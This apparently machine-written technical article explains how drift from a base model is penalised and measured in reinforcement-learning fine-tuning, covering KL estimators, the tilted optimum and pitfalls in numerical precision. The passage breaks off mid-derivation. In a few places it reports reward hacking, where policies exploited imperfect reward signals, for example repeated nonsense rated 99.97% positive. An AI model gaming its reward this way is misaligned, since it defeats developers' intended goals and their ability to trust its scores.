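# Measuring and limiting drift from the base model in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

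## The base policy, the reward and the penalty on drift

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning adjusts a working generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, so that its outputs earn a higher score. The score may come from a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, or from a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right. As training proceeds, the model's outputs become less like those of the model it started as. Researchers call this change drift and usually measure it as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of this divergence from the score. Developers also monitor it because it may indicate that the model has begun to exploit flaws in the score, produces less varied outputs or has forgotten older skills.

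Fine-tuning is meant to cause some drift. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was trained only to predict the next word, names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of dates and web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which went through several further stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. A penalty strong enough to keep a model answering like the base model would defeat the purpose of fine-tuning. In practice, developers have to decide how much drift to accept for a given gain in score.

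### Policies and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, written π(y|x) for an answer y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, so the model is a policy whose actions are answers. The base policy is the model before reinforcement learning begins. It may come straight from pretraining on web text, or it may already have had supervised fine-tuning on example answers that people wrote.

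Training then runs in a loop. The software takes a batch of prompts, samples answers from the current policy and computes a reward for each. It changes the network's weights slightly to make answers with high rewards more probable and answers with low rewards less probable. Then it samples again from the changed policy.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a learned model of human preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained this way. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, they trained the policy to raise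 that number using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restrains the size of each update. Much of the trouble with drift arises because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement and is fitted to a limited set of answers.

### KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same set of answers, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

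The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under p than under q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A divergence of one nat means that answers drawn from p are about 2.7 times as probable under p as under q, averaged as a geometric mean. KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because exchanging p and q changes its value.

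Reverse KL averages over samples from the trained policy, and forward KL averages over samples from the reference policy, the frozen model used for comparison, so the two can give very different values for the same change. Suppose the reference is the base policy, and it gives four possible answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If training removes A and doubles the other three to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, because every answer the trained policy still produces is twice as probable as before. The forward KL is infinite, because half of the base policy's samples are A and the trained policy never produces A. Suppose instead that the trained policy keeps the original proportions but produces a string of gibberish in 1% of its samples, and that the base policy would produce that string once in a billion samples. The forward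 KL is then about 0.01 nats, and the reverse KL is about 0.15 nats.

Forward KL is therefore sensitive to answers that a model has stopped giving, and reverse KL to answers that the old model would hardly ever have given. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture in his post-training course, ties each direction to a kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a fixed dataset, and minimising its loss amounts to minimising a forward KL from the data to the model. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, so reverse KL is the natural quantity to penalise, because the samples are already available and only need to be scored a second time under the reference policy. Estimating the KL reliably from those scores takes some care.

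### The penalised objective

The standard objective is the expected reward minus a multiple of the reverse KL:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts x. The penalty coefficient, beta, sets how much reward one nat of drift costs. With beta at 0.1, a change that adds one nat of drift has to bring at least 0.1 of extra reward to be worth making. A value of beta means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving beta.

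The KL divergence is an average over samples from the policy, so we can optimise the same objective by subtracting beta times the log ratio log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) from each sampled answer's reward and maximising the average. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so this penalty also splits into one term per token.

Reverse KL equals the negative entropy of the trained policy minus the average log-probability that the reference policy assigns to the trained policy's samples. Penalising it therefore rewards both randomness in the output and text that the reference policy would plausibly have produced.

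### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than large language models. Control theorists had studied agents that maximise a reward while staying close to some prior way of behaving, which they called KL control. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to generative networks. It trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to impose rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key, resolving leaps and not repeating the same note too often. A frozen copy of the original network served as the reference. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs dropped from 63% to almost nothing. A comparison run that used the rules alone erased what the network had learned from the songs, and the average log-probability of its notes under the frozen network fell to −3.65, the value expected from picking at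 random among the 38 possible actions.

Jaques and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty, all of which are still cited. Hand-written rewards are incomplete, so a model should learn mostly from data; an imperfect reward can be exploited; and a useful generator has to produce varied output. Their second experiment, on drug-like molecules, was an early example of exploitation. The model learned to score well by writing a single nitrogen atom again and again, or a long chain of carbons, and the researchers had to add deductions to the reward. Even then the finished model favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, in part because carbon was already very probable under the original network, and a penalty on drift does little to prevent exploits that are already probable under the base policy.

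In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the method to language models and to rewards learned from people. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty, the policy produced the same string of nonsense for every passage in the published samples, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy gave somewhat more varied nonsense with the same score. The penalty therefore kept the text readable by favouring text that is probable under the original model, not through the randomness it also encourages.

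In the human-preference tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty for more than limiting drift. The contractors judged only style, and the penalty was meant to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. It also kept the policy within the range of texts on which the reward model was reasonably accurate. The researchers aimed for a drift of 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations of about two dozen tokens.

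A bug in that project showed that a penalty on drift from the base model can keep text fluent without stopping the model from learning a wrong goal. The bug reversed the sign of the reward but left in place the penalty that kept the output close to natural language. The contractors had instructions to rate sexually explicit text lowest, so the model learned to write it fluently, whatever the prompt.

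Later RLHF papers kept the penalty but emphasised different reasons for it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the reference was a model already fine-tuned on summaries, and the paper describes the penalty as an entropy bonus that deters the policy from collapsing onto a single mode. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applied the penalty at every token against the supervised model and gave only one purpose for it, mitigating overoptimisation of the reward model. Even with the penalty, performance on public language benchmarks regressed, so the researchers mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning to counter this.

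Verifiable rewards weakened the case for a KL penalty. When a program checks the final answer to a maths problem, there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit, and Lambert judges such rewards much less prone to overoptimisation. This kind of training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. Many recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty so that the policy could learn more freely. Lambert's lecture reports that GLM-5's training recipe dropped it to speed up improvement and that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, were trained with neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and his co-workers measured the trade-off in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they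 settled on beta = 0. Other reasons for a penalty may still apply, because a check on the final answer does not reward readable working or variety.

### Drift as a cost and drift as a reading

With these recipes, "the KL" in a description of a training run can mean either a penalty in the objective or a logged measurement. When beta is above zero, the KL is part of the objective and changes what the policy learns. Software can still compute it from the same samples when beta is zero, but it then affects training only if a person acts on it. Lambert shows the curves of a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with beta at zero. Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbs while the logged KL rises and then fluctuates, a pattern he calls healthy. A very large KL usually points to a bug or a broken model.

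The results in the rest of this section describe the best policy under the penalised objective, so they apply to runs that penalise drift. A run that only logs drift may end near that policy, but its objective does not guarantee this.

### The tilted distribution

For a fixed prompt, the best policy has an exact formula. Write both terms of the objective as a single average over the policy's samples:

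$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and divide by it to obtain

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

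The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to π*.

This is the tilted distribution, in which each reference probability is multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and the results are renormalised. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. The relative probability of two answers depends only on their reference probabilities and the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the ratio is the same as under the reference policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws on this fact to explain effects on variety. The argument is not specific to text, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate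 Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same objective and formula for image generators.

In the earlier example of a prompt with four answers, suppose the base policy is the reference and a checker gives A a reward of 0 and B, C and D a reward of 1 each. At beta = 1, the weight of A stays at 0.50, while the weights of B, C and D are multiplied by e, giving 0.815, 0.408 and 0.136. The four weights sum to Z = 1.859, and dividing each weight by Z gives the middle row of this table.

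| beta | A | B | C | D | expected reward | drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.187 | 0.062 | 0.622 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.219 | 0.073 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.264 | 0.088 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.693 |

At beta = 1 the optimum scores 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620 on the penalised objective, compared with 0.500 for the unchanged base policy. Removing the wrong answer completely scores only 0.307, because eliminating the last wrong answers increases the penalty by more than it increases the reward. The table shows that reward rises by about 1.35 per nat of drift as beta falls from 2 to 1, but by only about 0.33 per nat as beta falls from 0.5 towards zero.

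A trained network may not reach this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated it for their sentiment task by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, their policies received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same drift, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the tilted distribution is more naturally interpreted as a Bayesian posterior than as the best policy under a penalty. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then renormalises to get a posterior. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/beta) is the weight of the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

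Their derivation assumes that rewards are never above zero, so that the weight, exp(reward), can be treated as the probability that an answer is acceptable. In the four-answer example, subtracting 1 from every reward meets this condition without changing the optimum. At beta = 1, A is then acceptable with probability 1/e, about 0.368, and the other answers are always acceptable. Anil and colleagues restate an old sampling result. If one draws answers from the base policy and keeps each with its probability of being acceptable, the kept answers follow the tilted distribution. Out of 1,000 draws, one would expect 500 As, of which 184 are kept, along with all 300 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 Ds. A therefore makes up 184 of the 684 kept answers, or 0.269, as in the table. The procedure needs no training, but it is wasteful when beta is small and few answers are kept.

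On this view the penalty helps define the goal. Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximisation puts all probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their reasons are that reward maximisation without distribution matching degenerates, and that related methods which match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. The unpenalised runs with verifiable rewards are evidence against the first reason as a description of practice. The mathematical result still holds, because it concerns the end point of optimisation and real runs stop well before that.

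The paper acknowledges that its Bayesian reading does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of drift in RLHF experiments, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as beta. The network may also be unable to represent the target posterior exactly, so defining the posterior does not guarantee that training will reach it.

### The least drift that full reward requires

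As beta approaches zero in the example, so does the chance of keeping an A. The posterior becomes the base policy conditioned on being correct, with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues illustrate this kind of yes-or-no filter with a chatbot that must never curse but should otherwise talk as before.

When beta is exactly zero, a policy that always answers B scores the same on the objective as the rescaled base policy, which answers B, C and D in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because both earn full reward. But they drift from the base policy by different amounts. A policy that always answers B drifts by −ln 0.30 = 1.204 nats, and one that always answers D drifts by 2.996 nats. The rescaled base policy drifts by 0.693 nats, the minimum for any policy with full reward.

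The proof takes one line. Let p be the base policy's success rate, here 0.5, and let π_c be the base policy conditioned on a correct answer, so that π_c(y) = π_base(y)/p for every correct y. For any policy π that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p\,\pi_c(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c)-\log p.$$

The divergence on the right cannot be negative, so the drift is at least −log p, and it equals −log p only when π is π_c. The policy that always answers B exceeds this minimum by 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511 nats. The excess comes from favouring B over C and D, which does not increase the reward from the checker.

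The minimum drift grows slowly as problems get harder. To become fully reliable, a base policy needs at least 2.3 nats if it succeeds one time in ten, 4.6 if it succeeds one time in a hundred, and 6.9 if it succeeds one time in a thousand. These figures are for a single prompt, but training sets mix easy and hard prompts. If half the prompts have a base success rate of 0.5 and half a rate of 0.01, perfect reliability requires at least 2.65 nats on average, with most of the drift on the hard half. Two runs with the same average drift may therefore differ in how much of it was needed to increase the reward. A developer who knows the base success rates can calculate a lower bound before training starts.

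## Measuring how far a language model has moved

To measure drift, a developer samples answers from the trained policy and compares the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to them.

1. Choose a reference checkpoint, a set of prompts and the sampling settings, and keep all of them fixed for every checkpoint in the comparison. The settings include the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and the maximum length of an answer.
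2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt from the trained policy.
3. Run each prompt and answer through both models, and record the log-probability that each model assigns to every token of the answer, given the tokens before it.
4. Subtract the reference's log-probabilities from the trained policy's, add up the differences within each answer, and average over answers and prompts.

The KL divergence measures drift from the base model only if the reference is the base model. Training software often logs the KL against whatever reference the penalty uses, and some training methods update that reference during the run. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the frozen reference with a running average of the policy's past weights. The KL to such an average can stay low while the policy moves far from the base model.

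### From whole answers to tokens

KL is defined as a sum over every possible answer. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that this set is infinite and that we should not expect an efficient way to compute KL exactly for neural language models. Limiting the length of answers hardly helps, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different answers of ten tokens.

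Like the penalty, the KL splits into one term per token, which makes the problem manageable:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the prefix, the part of the answer that comes before token t. Each term in the sum compares two distributions over the next token. Software can compute it exactly, since the vocabulary is finite. The average over prefixes still requires sampling, and the prefixes have to come from the trained policy. (For image generators that work by removing noise in steps, the corresponding sum runs over the steps.)

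### Three estimators that need only the sampled token

Most training software does not keep the whole next-token distribution. It stores one log-probability per token from each model and estimates each term of the sum from the token that the policy happened to draw. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas for doing this. If r is the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained policy's, they are

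$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r.$$

The k1 estimator is the plain log ratio. Its expected value is the KL by definition, so it is unbiased, but it is negative whenever the reference gives the sampled token a higher probability than the trained policy does. The k2 estimator is never negative, but its expected value is a different divergence, which is close to the KL only when the two distributions are close.

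The k3 estimator adds r − 1 to k1. This leaves the average unchanged because r averages to one under the trained policy. Multiplying each token's trained probability by r gives its reference probability, and the reference probabilities sum to one. Adding r − 1 also cancels part of the noise, since r − 1 is high when k1 is low. The k3 estimator is never negative because log r never exceeds r − 1.

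Suppose only two tokens can come next. The trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The true KL is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln(1/3) = 0.335 nats.

| estimator | reading if the policy draws the first token | reading if it draws the second | average | standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −1.099 | 0.335 | 0.72 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.604 | 0.313 | 0.15 |
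| k3 | 0.193 | 0.901 | 0.335 | 0.28 |
| full vocabulary | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0 |

Estimating this KL with a standard error of 0.01 nats would take about 5,100 samples with k1 and about 800 with k3. The k2 estimates vary least, but their average converges to 0.313 instead of the true KL.

The advantage of k3 over k1 is larger when the distributions are close together. Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL and that of k3 was 1.42 times. With a true KL of 0.5 nats, they were 2 and 1.7 times the KL. The bias of k2 grew from 0.2% to 25% of the true KL. k2 overestimated the KL in these tests but underestimates it in the two-token example, so no fixed correction will remove the bias.

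### When k3 misleads

The k3 estimator can be badly wrong when the trained policy has almost stopped giving an answer that the reference gives often. In the earlier example, the base policy gave answer A half the time, and training removed A and doubled the probabilities of B, C and D. Suppose instead that the trained policy still produces A once in a million samples. The true reverse KL is 0.693 nats, and k1 is almost exactly that on every B, C or D, but k3 is only 0.193. The missing 0.5 nats comes entirely from the rare A, for which k3 is about 500,000. A developer who draws a few thousand samples will probably miss A and get a very steady estimate that is less than a third of the true value.

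Amini and colleagues found that the k3 formula was severely unstable when applied to whole answers. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 short openings. With one sample per opening, k1 gave an average drift of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's spread to rare negative reviews, which the original model was far more likely to write, and its low average to numerical instability in computing the probability ratio.

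The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so it reaches extreme values much sooner than any single token's ratio. The usual practice is to apply k3 to each token and add the results, which is still unbiased for the whole answer. This reduces the risk of extreme values but doesn't remove it, because a policy can also give a single token far less probability than the base model does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an unbiased estimate can still produce a biased gradient when software uses it in the training update.

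### Using the full vocabulary

Amini and colleagues propose a lower-variance estimator. It samples prefixes as before, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, rather than estimating it from the sampled token, and then adds up the results. In the two-token example, it returns 0.335 whichever token the policy draws.

This is a case of Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known, here the prefix. The replacement does not change the expected value and cannot increase the variance. The total also cannot be negative, because none of its terms are, whereas an average of k1 readings can fall below zero by chance.

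In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 nats. This roughly halves the variance, so one answer gives about as precise an estimate as two scored with k1. The remaining noise comes from the prefixes, because only some answers lead into passages where the models disagree strongly.

When the two models are close at every token, the variance of k1 over a whole answer is roughly twice the KL, which helps in deciding how many answers to sample. A drift of 6.76 nats then implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 nats for a single answer and 0.16 nats for an average over 512 prompts, the value Amini and colleagues measured. With a drift of 4 nats and 100 answers, the standard error is about 0.28 nats, so a difference of 0.2 nats between two checkpoints could easily be noise.

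Amini and colleagues argue that the full calculation has the same order of running time, because a language model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Memory is a greater obstacle. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one answer of 4,000 tokens involves 600 million probabilities from each model. A separate evaluation can process these in pieces and discard each piece after use, but a training run that handles hundreds of answers at once has less memory to spare.

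Zhang and Ba compromise by computing the exact terms for the k most probable tokens, then drawing one token from the rest and weighting its term to stand for all of them. This estimate is unbiased for any k. Dropping the improbable tokens would introduce a bias: in the two-token example with k = 1, the first token contributes 0.555 nats and the second −0.220, so ignoring the second would overstate the KL by two thirds.

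### Samples from the wrong distribution

All of these estimates assume that the tokens were sampled from the policy being measured. Training software often breaks this assumption by sampling a large batch of answers and then updating the policy several times on it. After the first update, the answers come from an older policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that k3 is unbiased at a given prefix when the sampled token comes from the current policy.

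PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that tokens from any other source give a non-negative number that estimates neither direction of the KL. In the two-token example, k3 averages 0.618 when the tokens come from the reference, while the reverse KL is 0.335 and the forward KL is 0.382. One remedy is to weight each answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy. These weights vary widely for long answers, so drawing new samples is simpler for a measurement.

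Even new samples may come from a slightly different distribution, because most training systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two kinds of program token by token on an answer to a competition maths problem, using identical weights of the open model Qwen3-8B. The log-probabilities differed clearly, and at some positions the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens.

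The cause is computer arithmetic, where adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result after rounding. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) identifies several places where the programs diverge: they add up the terms of the attention calculation in different orders, they combine operations differently, and the text-generating program often stores intermediate results at lower precision.

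This mismatch can look like drift. If a developer takes the trained policy's log-probabilities from the text-generating program and the reference's from the training program, the measured drift will not be zero even if the model has not changed. Scoring both models in the same program with the same settings fixes this. Running the original pipeline on the base policy and an exact copy of it also gives a rough estimate of the error. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the numerical part of the mismatch as roughly constant during training. If so, it would distort early readings most, when the true drift is smallest.

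Rounding also affects the KL calculation itself. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) analyses this problem for distributions that almost coincide. Large positive and negative terms in the full-vocabulary sum then nearly cancel, and small errors in them can exceed the remaining KL. The k3 formula has a similar weakness. If log r is 0.0001, the correct value of k3 is 5 × 10⁻⁹, but rounding r to 32-bit precision can introduce an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, twelve times as large. Amos avoids subtracting nearly equal numbers by using a series that begins with half the square of log r.

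Few developers need to resolve a drift that small, but the problem matters in practice at lower precision. An average drift of 0.001 nats per token corresponds to typical log ratios of about 0.045. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. Storing log-probabilities with magnitudes in that range in bfloat16 before subtracting them can therefore distort much of the log ratio, and no later formula can recover differences lost to rounding. Amos studied the arithmetic in isolation and did not measure how much these errors affect large training runs.

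### Per token or per answer

A drift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over an answer of 4,000 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats over only about two dozen tokens, or roughly 0.25 nats per token. The two drifts are similar per answer but differ by a factor of 250 per token. Readers therefore can't interpret "KL = 0.25" unless the report states whether it was measured per token or per answer.

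Drift per token and drift per answer can move in opposite directions when training changes the length of answers. Suppose a policy drifts by 0.002 nats per token with 1,000-token answers, and later by 0.001 nats per token with 4,000-token answers. Drift per token has halved, but drift per answer has doubled from 2 to 4 nats. Reasoning models often write longer answers as training proceeds, so a developer should plot answer length next to drift. Cutting answers off at a length limit can lower the expected drift per answer but not raise it, because every token's KL is non-negative.

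The average drift per token for a set of answers depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and 5 nats of drift, and another has 1,900 tokens and 1.9 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 0.0035 nats per token. Averaging within each answer first and then across the two gives 0.0255, about seven times as much, because the short answer counts as much as the long one. The GRPO objective in Yao and colleagues uses the second method, dividing each answer's penalty by its own length.

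### Temperature and truncation

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below one makes probable tokens even more probable. In the two-token example, without any change to the weights, applying a temperature of 0.5 to both models raises the KL from 0.335 to 0.907 nats, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.096.

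A subtler error is to sample at one temperature and score at another. If the policy samples tokens at temperature 0.5 but the software records log-probabilities at temperature 1, k1 averages 0.588 nats in this example, which does not match the KL at either temperature.

Sampling rules such as top-p, which excludes the least probable tokens, cause a similar inconsistency if the recorded log-probabilities ignore the exclusion. Applying the rule to both models can make the problem worse, because the trained policy may sample a token that the rule excludes under the reference, which makes the reverse KL infinite. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation gives the cleanest comparison of the models themselves. If users will use the model with other settings, a separate measurement with those settings describes the change they will see.

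### The choice of prompts

Drift is an average over prompts, and training logs usually cover only the training prompts. A model trained on maths may also have changed how it answers medical questions or refuses dangerous requests, and the log would not show this.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on maths or programming, then tested behaviours that the training had not targeted, such as refusal, truthfulness and flattery. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards moved the scores by an average of 1.53 percentage points, compared with 4.96 for supervised fine-tuning. For 47 of the 60 combinations of model and metric, scores after reinforcement learning were statistically equivalent to the original scores within a margin of five points. Three combinations clearly shifted, all in Llama 3.1 8B, and one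 of these shifts was a large rise in hallucination. These are benchmark scores, not KL measurements, but they illustrate that one behaviour can change a great deal even when the average change is small.

Drift measurements are more informative when they use a fixed set of prompts from several domains, with some of them kept out of training, and report each domain separately. Even then, only a forward KL will detect answers that the policy no longer gives. Researchers have also examined forward KL as a predictor of lost skills.

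### Weights, embeddings and drift maps

Measuring how far the weights have moved is cheaper than measuring KL, because it needs neither prompts nor samples. A developer subtracts the old weights from the new ones and takes the length of the difference, for the whole network or for each layer. The difficulty is that two changes of equal length can affect the outputs very differently. For a small change δ in the weights, Zhang and Ba use the standard approximation

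$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in each direction. A long step in an insensitive direction may leave the outputs almost unchanged, and a short step in a sensitive one may alter them a lot. Weight distance can therefore help to locate a change within the network, but it is a poor substitute for KL when the question is how much the outputs have changed.

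Embedding distances compare vectors that represent text or a model's internal state. They can help because KL does not depend on what the text means. Suppose the base policy opens 99% of its answers with "Sure" and 1% with "Certainly", and training makes it always choose "Certainly". This adds 4.6 nats to the KL, although the answers mean the same as before. An embedding of the finished answer would probably change very little. But embedding distances can also understate important changes, since changing one digit in a calculation may make the answer wrong while barely moving the vector.

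Elcock and colleagues identified directions in the models' activations that correspond to seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, and tracked how these directions moved during fine-tuning. The movement correlated strongly with changes in behaviour, with coefficients of up to 0.95. During supervised fine-tuning, however, the distance from the original model kept growing even when some behaviours partly recovered. This internal distance can therefore reveal a change that a benchmark score no longer shows, but it does not directly measure how differently the model behaves.

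A per-token drift map shows each term of the KL sum at its position in the answer. In the "Certainly" example, it would show 4.6 nats at the first word and close to zero afterwards, so a developer could see at once that the drift is cosmetic. The full-vocabulary KL suits such maps better than k1, whose value at a single position depends heavily on which token the policy sampled. The token-by-token comparison of Qwen3-8B's log-probabilities is evidence that such maps can expose software faults. They are less reliable for finding where drift originates. Yao and colleagues stress that an early token changes the prefixes that follow it and therefore the KL at later positions, so a peak late in an answer may result from a token chosen much earlier.

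## Putting the penalty into the training update

An accurate estimate of drift can still produce a faulty penalty. The optimiser uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the objective changes as each weight changes. Two programs that log the same KL can compute very different gradients, depending on which estimator they use and where they insert it.

### Reward placement and loss placement

PPO-style software subtracts beta times each token's log ratio from the reward and treats this penalty as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds beta times the estimate to the loss, the function that the optimiser minimises, and automatic differentiation computes how the estimate changes with the weights. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses k3 as the estimate.

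GRPO's designers chose k3 because it is an unbiased, low-variance estimate of the KL. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) objects that these properties make k3 good for measuring the KL but guarantee nothing about the gradient.

Reward scaling also affects the placements differently. The DeepSeek-V3 version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a right-or-wrong reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.3 when one in ten is. Dividing by it multiplies the reward's contribution to the gradient by 2 in the first case and 3.3 in the second, but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged, so the same beta restrains the policy less on the harder prompt. Yao and colleagues analyse such prompt-dependent factors and conclude that a token-level KL correction should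 be added after this scaling step, not in the reward.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let K(y) be the drift estimate from one sampled answer. Its average is the sum of π(y)K(y) over all answers, and a change in the weights alters both factors. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[K(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla K(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[K(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

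The first term, the path-wise term, describes how the estimate changes for a fixed answer. The second, the score-function term, describes how the mix of sampled answers changes.

Putting the penalty estimate in either the loss or the reward keeps only one of the gradient's two terms. An estimate in the loss contributes only the path-wise term, because automatic differentiation treats sampled tokens as fixed data. An estimate in the reward contributes only the score-function term, because a policy-gradient update multiplies each answer's reward by ∇log π(y).

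The estimator determines which term matters. ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities always sum to one.

For k1, the path-wise term is the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero, so the score-function term is the entire gradient. k1 therefore gives the correct gradient on average when it is in the reward, but adds only zero-mean noise to the gradient when it is in the loss, at any beta.

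For k3, with r again the reference's probability divided by the trained policy's, differentiating gives (1 − r)∇log π(y). The 1 contributes nothing on average, and multiplying by r turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference:

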